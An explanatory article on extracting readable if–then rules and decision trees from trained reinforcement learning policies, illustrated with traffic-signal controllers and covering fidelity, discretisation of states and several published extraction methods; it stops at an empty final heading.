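# Extracting rules from reinforcement learning policies with discrete states

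## Policies, rules and traffic signals: the basics

Rule extraction methods restate what a trained model does as rules that a person can read. They were first developed for neural networks that sort cases into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease, and much of the early work dates from the 1990s and early 2000s. Researchers have since applied rule extraction to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to control, for example, a game character, a robot or a set of traffic lights. What the program has learned is usually stored in a neural network as numbers with no obvious meaning. A rule such as "if a car waits on the north road, give north–south green" describes part of the program's behaviour in words, so an engineer can check it or object to it.

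Road agencies have a particular reason to want such rules. They are liable for drivers' safety and so insist on controllers they can interpret and regulate (Ault, Hanna and Sharon, 2019, *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*), and a deep neural network does not meet that demand.

### How a controller learns

The *state* is the information the controller has at a given moment, written as a list of variables, such as the number of cars in each lane. The *action* is what the controller does next, such as giving green to the north–south road. The action and a good deal of chance, such as when new cars arrive, determine the next state and the *reward*, a single number that scores the outcome. For a traffic light, the reward is often negative because it counts delay. The *policy* is the function that maps each state to the controller's action. Some policies assign a probability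 to every action, but a policy that always gives the same action for the same state is easier to turn into rules.

The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over an episode, meaning one complete run, for instance a simulated rush hour. During training most methods work with a discounted version of it,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third of its face value, so a queue that forms much later has some bearing on the present choice.

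A return belongs to a whole run, though, and the controller has to pick one action at a time. This is what Q-values are for. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Anyone who had the correct Q-values could simply take the action with the largest one in each state. Q-learning is a way of estimating them from experience. It starts with guesses and corrects one guess after every step, by a formula that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives in its standard form:

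Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ possible in that state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current guess is −20, the reward is −3, the best Q-value in the new state is −10, and γ is 0.9. The update then moves the guess toward −3 + 0.9 × (−10) = −12. With α = 0.5, it moves halfway, from −20 to −16.

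A table of such guesses works only when there are few states, and forty yes-or-no variables make about a trillion. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the Q-values. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the paper that gave these networks their name, uses a network that takes only the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. It needs one pass to estimate all the Q-values for a state, while some earlier designs also took the action as input and needed a separate pass for each action. The controller normally picks the action with the highest Q-value, so if the outputs for some state are −12 for north–south green and −20 for east–west green, it gives north–south green. The usual exception is exploration, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes, where the program occasionally picks an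 action at random to find out what it leads to.

The final choice is therefore easy to understand, but the calculation that produced the −12 is too large for anyone to follow. In *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*, Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020) trained a network for a single junction. It had five hidden layers of 400 units each, which makes 640,000 weights between those layers alone.

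### What a signal controller observes and chooses

A *movement* is a stream of traffic through a junction, such as the cars from the east that turn left. Two movements conflict if their paths cross. A *phase* is a set of movements that get green together, normally ones that don't conflict. American engineers, however, often give each movement its own phase number and run two compatible phases at the same time. The glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* covers both uses by defining a phase as a timing unit for one or more movements. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a combination of movements served at the same time. This sense is handier for writing rules, because a phase is then exactly what the controller chooses.

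Detectors in or above the road surface register vehicles. Most of the guidance in the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) assumes "presence mode", in which a detector sends its signal for as long as a vehicle is in the detection zone. The controller uses these signals to choose a phase, which the lights display. In *actuated control*, the prevailing practice, hand-written logic in the controller extends or ends a phase according to the detected demand. Traffic engineers are therefore used to rule-based controllers.

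A learning controller replaces the hand-written logic with a learned policy. Researchers disagree about which inputs the policy should receive. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) use the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. Their controller chooses among eight compatible combinations of movements, and its reward is minus the total delay of all vehicles, scaled. In simulations of a hypothetical four-way junction, it cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement, compared with an optimised actuated controller. A version trained on a single traffic pattern did worse when the pattern changed substantially, and Kwesiga and colleagues still regard field deployment as a future goal.

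Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, use a simpler formulation. The state is the number of vehicles in each lane plus the current phase, the action is to keep that phase or move to the next in a fixed order, and the reward is minus the total queue length. They also show, for a simplified junction, why this reward is enough. Each moment a car spends in a queue adds one to the queue length summed over time and one to the total delay, so the two totals are equal. Because driving time on an empty road is fixed, a policy that minimises the average queue also minimises average travel time.

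Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues went further and dropped the counts. They divided the approach roads into cells and recorded one bit per cell, 1 if it contained any vehicle and 0 if not. Their controller chooses among four phases. Bits are useful because logical methods can work with them directly, whereas counts and times first need discretisation, which replaces a numerical value with one of a few levels.

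### A junction with eight states

Their junction shrinks easily to a size that fits on a page. Keep three bits:

- N is 1 if a car waits on the north–south road.
- E is 1 if a car waits to go straight on the east–west road.
- L is 1 if a car waits to turn left from the east–west road.

The signal has three phases. NS serves the north–south road, EW serves straight east–west traffic, and EWL serves east–west left turns. Suppose a network has learned a policy that gives green to NS if N is 1, otherwise to EWL if L is 1, and otherwise to EW. An engineer who doesn't know this policy can still feed the network all eight states and record the phase it chooses for each.

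| N | E | L | Phase that gets green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | EW |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | EWL |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | EW |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | EWL |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | NS |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | NS |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | NS |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | NS |

A *rule* joins a condition on the state to an action, and a *rule set* is a collection of rules that together describe the policy. Three rules cover the whole table:

1. If N = 1, give NS green.
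2. If N = 0 and L = 1, give EWL green.
3. If N = 0 and L = 0, give EW green.

These rules can be in any order, because exactly one of them applies in each state. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls an unordered collection of rules like this a decision set. In a decision list, the order matters, because the policy follows the first rule that applies. The policy is shorter as a list ("if N, NS; else if L, EWL; else EW"), but the reader has to remember that the second rule applies only when N is 0.

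A *decision tree* arranges the same tests as a branching diagram. Each internal node tests a condition, and each end point, or leaf, names an action. Here the top node tests N. If N is 1, the branch ends in a leaf marked NS. If N is 0, a second node tests L and leads to EWL or EW. Each path from the top node to a leaf gives one rule, made by joining the tests along the path with "and", so the three leaves give the three rules above.

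A tree that tested E at the top could compute the same policy, but it would have to repeat the tests of N and L on both sides. It would have six leaves instead of three, and E would appear in all six rules although it never changes the outcome. A variable's appearance in a rule is therefore weak evidence that the policy depends on it, although the policy cannot depend on a variable that is missing from a complete and correct rule set.

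E, the reading from the detector for straight east–west traffic, does not appear in the rules for this junction. The table confirms this, since any two rows that differ only in E have the same phase. The lights would therefore behave the same if that detector broke. Cars going straight east or west get a green light only when nobody else is waiting.

The rule for NS ought to worry the engineer more. The policy chooses NS in all four states where N = 1, so a single car on the north–south road keeps every east–west car waiting. The bits are the same for one car and for twenty, so the length of the east–west queue cannot alter the choice. If a north–south car is waiting at every decision, the east–west road never gets a green light. That might be tolerable if the north–south road carries one car an hour, but it would be a disaster on a busy street. The table already contains this information,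 but a reader could miss it even among eight rows, and a table with a trillion rows would be impractical to print.

### Extracting rules and learning them directly

The engineer began with a finished policy and looked for rules that reproduce it. Rules found this way are called *extracted rules*. An engineer can also train a controller whose policy consists of rules from the start, without a separate network. The two kinds of rules may look identical on paper, but an extracted rule can misdescribe what the network running the lights does. A directly learned rule avoids this error because the controller follows the rule itself, though the rule may still control traffic badly.

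Both approaches are common. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and counted 54 that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit an understandable substitute to an opaque policy. Half of the substitutes are decision trees and only two are sets of if–then rules, but this difference matters little because a tree is easy to convert into rules.

Ault and colleagues learn a readable controller directly instead of extracting one from a trained network, and they use a formula rather than rules. The formula scores each possible phase from quantities such as the number of stopped cars. It must be monotonic, meaning that an increase in any one quantity can push a phase's score in only one direction. They object to extraction because the network has to finish training first, so nobody could read a controller while it was learning at a live junction.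 The objection is fair, but they still needed a network. When they tried to train the formula by Q-learning alone, it could not reach a reasonable policy even in artificially light traffic, so they trained it to imitate a Q-network that learned alongside it. The best version cut delay by up to 19.4 per cent compared with actuated control.

Rudin and colleagues object to extraction on principle, at least for high-stakes decisions. They argue that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation kept alongside a model must be wrong somewhere. When the two disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. The argument is correct for the toy junction, where the three rules match the network in all eight states and a city could use the rules instead. It is less decisive where a trained network is already in use, or where no short rule set performs as well.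 People then still need to find out what the network does, and imperfect rules may be the best way to do so, provided that their errors are measured.

### Fidelity and return

*Fidelity* is the share of states in which the extracted rules choose the same action as the policy. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, distinguished it from accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right. On a set of heart-disease records, their extracted tree agreed with the network in 94.1 per cent of test cases and was correct in 81.8 per cent, while the network was correct in 84.5 per cent. Bewley (2020) observes in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* that reinforcement learning has no "correct" action to compare with, and performance is judged by the return. To measure the return of extracted rules, we let them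 control the junction in place of the network and add up the reward.

High fidelity does not guarantee a good return. For example, two faulty descriptions of the toy policy each disagree with it in two of the eight states, so each has a fidelity of 75 per cent if every state counts equally. The first, "if N, NS; otherwise EW", leaves out left turns, so a left-turning driver would wait at red for ever if these rules controlled the lights. The second, "if N, NS; otherwise EW if E; otherwise EWL", puts straight traffic ahead of left turns. It would serve the east–west cars in a different order, and in light traffic its return should be close to that of the original policy.

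A substitute that agrees with a policy more often can still earn a lower return. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted readable substitutes to a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0 per cent of states and earned 45.6 per cent of its return. A logistic regression, which computes a probability for each action from a weighted sum of the state variables, agreed in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of the network's return. The network was one of the weaker ones in the experiment, so it is less surprising that an imperfect copy could beat it.

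Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary check. Bewley would accept that only if the rules will replace the network. If the network stays in charge and the rules exist to help people understand it, he regards a higher return than the network's as a bad sign, because the rules may be hiding the network's faults. For a city that wants to know what its traffic lights are doing, Bewley's view seems right. A copy of the toy policy that gave the east–west road its fair share of green would be a better controller, but it would hide the fault the engineer most needed to find, which is that the original policy gives that road too little.

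## Why many extraction methods need discrete states and actions

The engineer could check the toy junction completely because it has only eight states and three phases. Suppose the city replaces the north–south detector with a camera that measures the queue in metres, so that N can be any number from 0 to 200. The table would then need infinitely many rows, and several methods for producing or using rules would stop working. They fail at different operations, and some failures are easier to repair than others.

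### Four operations that need separate states

Propositional logic builds formulas from statements that are either true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A record from the toy junction becomes "not N, and E, and L, and the phase is EWL". A variable with a few possible values is nearly as easy to translate, since each value gets its own statement. But a measurement such as "7.3 metres" is neither true nor false, so someone must first turn it into a statement such as "the queue is longer than 7 metres". Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues compile a controller's records into one large formula, so they accept only discrete states and actions. They leave the choice of thresholds for continuous measurements to future work and expect it to be hard.

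Counting also fails when states are continuous. In the toy table, NS appears in four of the eight rows, so the policy chooses NS in half of all states. Counts are also useful to someone who has only records of the policy's decisions. If the state N = 0, E = 1, L = 1 appears forty times and the lights give green to EWL every time, that is decent evidence of what the policy does there. With the camera, however, a queue of exactly 7.31 metres may appear only once, so nearly every count is 1. One could compare lengths instead and say, for instance, that the policy chooses NS over 190 of the 200 metres. With dozens of variables, though, that means computing volumes in dozens of dimensions, which is much harder than counting rows.

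An engineer might also ask what small change would have altered a decision. In the state N = 0, E = 1, L = 1, the policy chooses EWL. Flipping N changes the phase to NS, flipping L changes it to EW, and flipping E changes nothing. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) automates this search for discrete states by moving outward one unit step at a time. A queue length of 7.3 metres has no unit step, because a shorter step always exists. There may not even be a nearest state with a different action. If the policy switches to NS for every queue longer than 10 metres, then 10.1 metres is an answer, but 10.01 is nearer and 10.001 nearer still. A person would accept "just over 10 metres", but to automate the search, someone has to choose a step size.

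The last operation is exact optimisation, which searches for the tree of a given size that earns the highest return and proves that no other tree of that size earns more. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) does this with a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints, with some of the unknowns restricted to whole numbers. The method learns a tree directly from a full description of the problem, including the probability of every transition, rather than by imitating a network.

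One of their test problems is a junction of two roads, with room for five waiting cars on each side and a controller that decides when to switch the lights. It has 361 states and two actions. For a tree with three layers of tests, which means seven tests and eight leaves, every state adds 11 unknowns to the program:

- seven for the direction the state takes at each test;
- two for the action the tree gives it;
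- two for how often the controller takes each action there.

Every state also adds 27 constraints. The complete program has 4,127 unknowns and 9,762 constraints. All but 156 of the unknowns and 15 of the constraints belong to individual states, so the program would be infinitely long if there were infinitely many states.

Even when the set of states is finite, finding the best tree can take too long. The solver needed about 20 minutes on average to prove that its three-layer tree for the junction was the best of that size, and that tree did as well as the best policy of any size. For a game of tic-tac-toe with 2,424 states, it could not complete a proof in two hours. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, reduce the work by searching only over the tree's tests and leaf actions and then handling each state separately. They tried problems with up to 7,958 states. Given an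 hour for each problem, the basic version of their method found a better tree than Vos and Verwer's on five of nine problems. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, search for the shallowest tree that is optimal or nearly so, and their method beat the leading solver based on a mixed-integer linear program by orders of magnitude. It can also shrink trees made by other programs. For a problem with 1.5 million states, it made one such tree 90 per cent smaller and lost 1 per cent of the optimal performance. All three methods assume a finite set of states.

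### What discrete actions make easier

If the controller chooses from a short list of phases, extraction becomes a classification task. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes via Decision-Tree Learning* (2024) treats the state variables as features and the actions as labels. Any classification algorithm can then learn to sort traffic states into NS, EW and EWL. Each action can also have its own rule set, learned by treating the records with that action as positive examples and all others as negative ones. Discrete labels also let a tree learner stop splitting a branch once all its states have the same label.

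Suppose the controller also chooses how long the green lasts, and its network has learned to give 5 seconds plus 0.4 seconds for every metre of queue. For queues of up to 100 metres, the green lasts between 5 and 45 seconds. A tree with one fixed duration per leaf can only approximate this in steps. It needs ten leaves, each covering 10 metres of queue, to stay within 2 seconds of the network everywhere. The formula itself takes one line, so for continuous actions, extraction methods usually put a formula in each region. A rule then has the form "if the queue is in this region, compute the duration with this formula".

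Continuous actions also require a different measure of fidelity. The share of states in which the network and the rules choose identical actions is close to zero if their outputs differ slightly, such as 17.3 and 17.4 seconds, even though no driver would notice the difference. The usual replacement is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the two actions.

Discrete actions also matter during training. A deep Q-network picks the action with the highest estimated value from a short list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that when actions are continuous, finding the best one is an optimisation problem that has to be solved again at every update. Continuous controllers therefore tend to come from other methods, which train a network to output the action itself.

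### How quickly the states multiply

A drawback of discrete states is that their number grows quickly. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible states, so each additional detector doubles the number. The toy junction has 2³ = 8 states. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues divided each of eight movements into ten cells, which gives 80 bits and 2⁸⁰ states, or about 1.2 million billion billion. For each controller, they collected records from 100 simulations of 5,400 seconds each, with at least 10 seconds between decisions, which gives at most 54,000 records. Even if no state repeated, these records would cover at most one state in 22 billion billion.

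The comparison is a little unfair, since many of those states would never occur on a real road. But nobody has a list of the states that can occur, and the evidence is far from enough to support any claim about what the controller does "in all states".

The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of numerical variables. If each of d variables has k levels, there are kᵈ states. The numbers below are for a junction where the state is the queue in each lane.

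| Levels per queue | States with 8 lanes | States with 16 lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 6,561 | about 43 million |
| 5 | 390,625 | about 153 billion |
| 10 | 100 million | 10 million billion |

Using three queue levels for each of eight lanes would keep the number of states just within the range that Xiong and colleagues tested, while five levels would give about fifty times as many states as their largest problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that coarse discretisation "loses important detail" and fine discretisation "creates too many states". With three levels, queues of eight and fourteen cars might both count as "medium", and no rule written in those levels could treat them differently.

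This growth in the number of states affects some methods much less than others. Exact optimisation must include every state in its program, whereas a search for a nearby state with a different action only has to check neighbouring states. An 80-bit state has 80 neighbours that differ in one bit, 3,160 that differ in two and 82,160 that differ in three, and a computer can check them all quickly. Rules also avoid listing every state, since a rule that tests three of the 80 bits covers an eighth of all states. This is the main reason to want rules, although a short rule may be wrong in many states that nobody has recorded.

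### Trees that place their own thresholds

Discretising in advance is often unnecessary, because ordinary decision-tree programs accept numerical data and choose the thresholds themselves. Suppose the recorded phase is east–west green for north–south queues of 12.4 and 18.0 metres, and north–south green for queues of 31.7 and 40.2 metres. The program sorts the four values and tries a cut halfway between each neighbouring pair, at 15.2, 24.85 and 35.95. Only the cut at 24.85 separates the two phases, so the tree tests whether the queue is longer than 24.85 metres. Any other threshold between 18.0 and 31.7 metres would fit these records equally well.

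Ordinary decision trees test one variable at a time, so they need many leaves to represent some simple policies. For example, a traffic-light controller might give north–south green whenever the north–south queue is longer than the east–west queue, with zero to nine cars in each. An ordinary tree needs at least 19 leaves to get all 100 states right, because its regions are rectangles and the boundary between the two phases runs diagonally. A tree that could test the difference between the queue lengths would need two leaves.

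### Slanted planes: ORCAID

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses trees in which each test compares a weighted sum of the state variables with a threshold, cutting the state space with a slanted plane. Each leaf holds a linear formula for every component of the action. The method accepts states that mix continuous and true-or-false variables, and it doesn't need to discretise them first. That matters for its largest task, a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah, because the state has 17 variables and ten levels for each would give 10¹⁷ states.

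The program first runs the network and groups the visited states into clusters, so that states near the start of each run don't dominate the data. It adds a little random noise to the cluster centres and records the network's action in each resulting state. To grow the tree, it draws many planes through randomly chosen states at each node, fits a linear formula on either side of each plane, and keeps the plane with the smallest error. If the error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the plane. The program then drops variables that hardly affect a formula and merges neighbouring regions where one formula fits nearly as well as two. Finally, it runs the task using the rules, finds states where they differ strongly from the network, and refits them with the network's actions added to the data.

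The clearest result comes from Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Two rules performed as well as the network. One sets the force to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the position and v the velocity. Because the method scales both variables to lie between 0 and 1, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the car pushes right in one region and left in the other.

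Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared their rules with ordinary trees and other rule learners on nine tasks. One of those learners was Cubist, an older program whose rules apply linear formulas when conditions on single variables are met. The table shows each model's return on five of the tasks as a percentage of the network's, with the model's size in brackets, measured roughly as the number of conditions and coefficients.

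| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
| Half Cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

ORCAID's reduction in model size is large and consistent here, but its gain in return is less so, since Cubist did better on Swimmer and Half Cheetah. A model with 3,215 conditions and coefficients is also too long for a person to work through, even if it is much shorter than the alternatives. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models judge how understandable the rules were, and the models generally preferred ORCAID's, but no people took part. A weighted sum of five joint angles and velocities may be compact but still mean little to an engineer.

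The rules were useful for finding faults. Swimmer is a simulated snake-like robot with a symmetrical body, so a good policy should treat mirrored positions alike. The researchers mirrored the condition of a rule and made the controller follow the new rule wherever it applied, while the network chose the actions everywhere else. This raised the return by 4.2 per cent in the best case, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry. A model with only two regions was often enough to expose such a weakness.

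### Nearest-point regions: the Voronoi method

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the states by choosing reference states and assigning every other state to the nearest one, without any tests on variables. The resulting regions are Voronoi cells, and each has its own linear formula for the action.

The program starts with one cell and fits its formula to the network's actions. From time to time, it follows a recorded run and checks how well the formulas match. If a cell's average error grows too large and the current state is far enough from the cell's reference point, that state becomes the reference point of a new cell. The program also merges neighbouring cells whose formulas have nearly the same coefficients. In the last part of training, it keeps the cells fixed and only improves the formulas.

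On Mountain Car, the method and the network both had a mean return of 93.5, and the best version of the method had 32 cells. The method did worse on a navigation task in which the controller must reach a corner of a square and avoid a pit in the middle. The network averaged 16.6 on this task and the extracted policies 12.7, partly because some of them steered into the pit. The network's policy changes abruptly around the pit, and a few linear formulas can easily fail to represent such a change.

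*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) describes a later version that uses the Q-values the original controller learned. It adds new cells where the current formula's action has a low Q-value, instead of wherever that action differs from the network's. For a simulated lunar lander, this gave about 56 formulas and a return of 154.8, against 161.8 for the network. Placing the cells at random took 152 formulas and gave a return of 160.8. For a two-legged walking robot, the method needed 117 formulas, and the return fell from 313 to 226. A weakness of the criterion is that a low Q-value can mean either a bad action or a bad situation. A lander about to crash has low Q-values for every action, so an extra formula there won't help.

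The formulas can be readable. One run on Mountain Car produced only three cells, and the formula for the cell around the valley floor is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, with x and v in their original units. At x = −0.573, a stationary car gets a force of about −0.5, which pushes it left. If the car is rolling right at 0.02, the force is about +0.3, which pushes it right. The car therefore builds up its swing.

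The borders between cells are hard to interpret because a reader has to compute the distance from the current state to the reference points to know which formula applies. Deproost and colleagues concede that this makes a cell difficult to describe, and they suggest that future versions should divide the state space along its axes, as trees do. Distance also becomes a poor measure of similarity in high dimensions, because two states can differ only in the one variable that matters and still count as close.

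### Dividing the states before or during extraction

All of these methods divide the states into a finite number of regions. A rule set with m different tests can produce at most 2ᵐ patterns of passes and failures, and two states with the same pattern always fall under the same rule. The Voronoi method has as many regions as reference points. A formula lets the action vary within a region, but the number of regions stays finite even when the camera can report infinitely many queue lengths. The engineer can either divide the states before extraction or let the fitting program do it.

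Dividing continuous values into ranges before extraction makes it possible to use logic, counting and step-by-step search. It also lets the engineer choose thresholds with a physical meaning, such as the length of a turning lane. However, a threshold may be in the wrong place. If the policy changes its action at a queue length of 25 metres but the only threshold is at 20, queues of 22 and 28 metres fall in the same range, and no rule based on these ranges can be right about both. A program that chooses the thresholds during extraction can follow the policy more closely, but the thresholds then depend on which states were recorded.

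The two approaches can be combined by fitting an ordinary tree to the numerical records and turning each of its thresholds into a true-or-false variable for a logical method. These variables are not independent, however. If one is "longer than 10 metres" and another is "longer than 25 metres", a queue can't fail the first test and pass the second, so a program that counts that combination will include impossible states.

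## Choosing the description of the state

The thresholds determine what the rules can express, whether an engineer or a program sets them. A *predicate* is a test on the state with a few possible answers, such as whether the queue is long. The *state description* is the set of predicates or variables available for writing rules, and a *region* contains all the states that share the same values for them. Rules must give the same action to every state in a region, so a poor choice of predicates limits how well the rules can match the policy, whatever method fits them.

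### The ceiling on fidelity

Suppose an engineer has 100 records of a controller that either keeps the current phase or switches to the other road. The state is the number of cars waiting at red.

| Cars waiting | Records | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 40 | keep |
| 4–5 | 20 | keep |
| 6 or more | 40 | switch |

The engineer calls a queue "long" if it has four or more cars. The long region then contains 60 records, 20 with "keep" and 40 with "switch", and a rule has to pick one action for all of them. The better choice is "switch", which matches the controller in 40 records. In the short region, "keep" matches it in all 40. No rule learner can therefore produce rules that agree with the controller in more than 80 of the 100 records. If "long" means six or more cars, each region contains only one action and the rules can agree with the controller in all 100.

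The same argument works for any description. Let n be the number of records and n(g, a) the number in region g with action a. Rules that choose a in region g agree with the policy in n(g, a) of that region's records, which is largest when a is the region's commonest action. The choice in one region doesn't affect the others, so the best rules take the commonest action everywhere:

highest possible fidelity = (1/n) × Σ over regions g of [max over actions a of n(g, a)]

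*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point for grids of thresholds. The grid determines the best achievable fidelity, and the rule learner only searches for a short list of rules that reaches it.

This ceiling is easy to compute before fitting any rules, and it helps show whether a problem lies in the predicates or the rule learner. If the rules have a fidelity of 79 per cent, a ceiling of 80 per cent means the engineer needs better predicates, while a ceiling of 98 per cent means the predicates are fine and the problem is in the rule learner. A sensible baseline is the ceiling with no predicates, which here is 60 per cent, the share of the most common action, "keep".

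Adding a threshold can never lower the ceiling, because both parts of a split region can keep the old action, and it may raise the ceiling if another action suits one part better. But with enough thresholds, every distinct state gets its own region, and the ceiling on the records approaches 100 per cent whether or not the regions help predict what the controller does in new states. A fairer test is to choose each region's action from one set of records and count the agreements in another.

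Extra levels also bring diminishing returns. If the controller gives green to whichever road has the longer queue, and all queue lengths up to some maximum are equally likely, dividing each queue into B equal levels creates B² regions. The action varies only within the B regions where both queues are on the same level. The best rules are wrong in half of each such region, so their total error is B × 1/B² × 1/2 = 1/(2B). The highest possible accuracy is therefore 75 per cent with two levels, 90 per cent with five and 95 per cent with ten.

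Garrido-Merchán proves a general version. If the policy's boundaries are reasonably simple and the visited states are spread smoothly, the error of the best rules is at most a constant divided by B. However, the number of rules increases with B, at least in proportion to Bᵈ⁻¹ for a boundary that runs diagonally across d variables. With eight queues, doubling the number of levels halves the bound on the error but multiplies the minimum number of rules by 128. In the two-road example, a single predicate that compares the queues would avoid this increase and give a ceiling of 100 per cent.

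The ceiling counts all records equally, which can hide a serious loss. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy agent that sees a traffic light and moves in one of four directions. The light is yellow about 50 per cent of the time, red 45 per cent and green 5 per cent. The agent always goes left at yellow and up at green. At red it picks left, down or right at random. It earns a reward only for going up at green.

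Rules with one fixed action per colour can match at most a third of the random choices at red, so they can match at most 50 + 5 + 15 = 70 per cent of choices overall. Adding predicates about the light would not raise this limit. Merging green with yellow in the description lowers it by only 5 points, to 65 per cent, but the rules then miss every move that earns a reward.

### Experts, medians and small trees

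An expert can use knowledge of the task to set thresholds. At the junction with 100 records, the engineer might have chosen four cars because the turning lane holds four. Everyone who works on the junction would then understand the predicate "the lane is full", although the ceiling is only 80 per cent. An expert can also suggest combinations of variables, such as a comparison of two queues. But experts may name things that are not in the controller's input, such as an approaching ambulance.

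A second option is the median, which puts half the records on each side and requires no knowledge of the task. If ten of the twenty records in the middle group have four cars and the other ten have five, the median is 4.5. All 50 records below it have the action "keep", and 40 of the 50 above it have "switch", so the ceiling is 90 per cent. This is better than the expert's threshold, but only by luck, since the median does not depend on the actions. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* that the median also separates nearly identical states if many records lie close to it.

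They propose fitting a small decision tree to each variable separately, with the recorded actions as labels, and using the tree's thresholds as predicates. A tree gives as many levels as it has leaves, so a tree with two leaves gives one threshold and two levels. The program chooses thresholds that reduce the *Gini impurity*, which is the chance that two records drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different actions. For all 100 records, this is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. After a split, the program averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes.

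| "Long" means | Who or what sets it | Impurity after the split | Ceiling on fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more cars | expert | 0.27 | 80% |
| more than 4.5 | median | 0.16 | 90% |
| more than 5.5 | small tree | 0 | 100% |

The tree is clearly better here because the action depends on a single variable. For the controller that compares two queues, the best single threshold for each queue is the middle of its range, which is also the median. Accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent either way. Looking at one variable at a time cannot reveal that the action depends on the difference between the queues.

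### Autonomous Policy Explanation

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents an early system that uses predicates to explain robots' policies. The system aims to let people who work alongside robots ask about the robots' behaviour and find faults without being experts. Its method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, works with both hand-written and learned controllers, including deep networks.

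Each predicate in the method is true or false, so a state becomes a string of bits. To answer a question such as "When do you give north–south green?", the program collects the strings recorded with that action. It then uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, to look for the shortest description that covers them.

The toy junction with the bits N, E and L shows how the algorithm works. The policy gives NS green in the states 100, 101, 110 and 111. The algorithm merges strings that differ in exactly one bit and replaces that bit with a dash:

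1. 100 and 101 become 10–, while 110 and 111 become 11–.
2. 10– and 11– become 1––.

Only the first bit is left, so the answer is "when a car waits on the north–south road". For EW, the states 000 and 010 merge into 0–0, meaning nobody is waiting on the north–south road or to turn left. In larger problems, the merged patterns can overlap, and the algorithm ends by choosing a smallest set of patterns that covers all the original strings.

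The algorithm ignores how often each string occurs, which matters when the predicates are too coarse to separate the actions. In the example with 100 records and a threshold at four cars, "keep" occurs 40 times with a short queue and 20 times with a long one, so both strings, 0 and 1, are on the list for "keep". They merge into a single dash, which leaves no condition. The program could then report at most that the controller may keep the phase in any state, which is true but does not help the user.

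Terra and colleagues encountered this problem with CartPole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and with Mountain Car. With one threshold per variable, CartPole has four bits and 16 possible strings, and Mountain Car has two bits and four. For at least one action in each task, every possible string appeared in the records, so Hayes and Shah's method gave no explanation for either task. A single unusual record is enough to put a string on the list, so collecting more records can make the problem worse.

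The algorithm also needs more computation as the number of predicates n grows, roughly in proportion to 3ⁿ/n. A lunar lander with eight variables and one threshold for each has n = 8, so 3ⁿ/n is about 820. If each variable needs separate true-or-false predicates for "low", "medium" and "high", n rises to 24 and 3ⁿ/n to about 12 billion.

### Median and tree thresholds on four tasks

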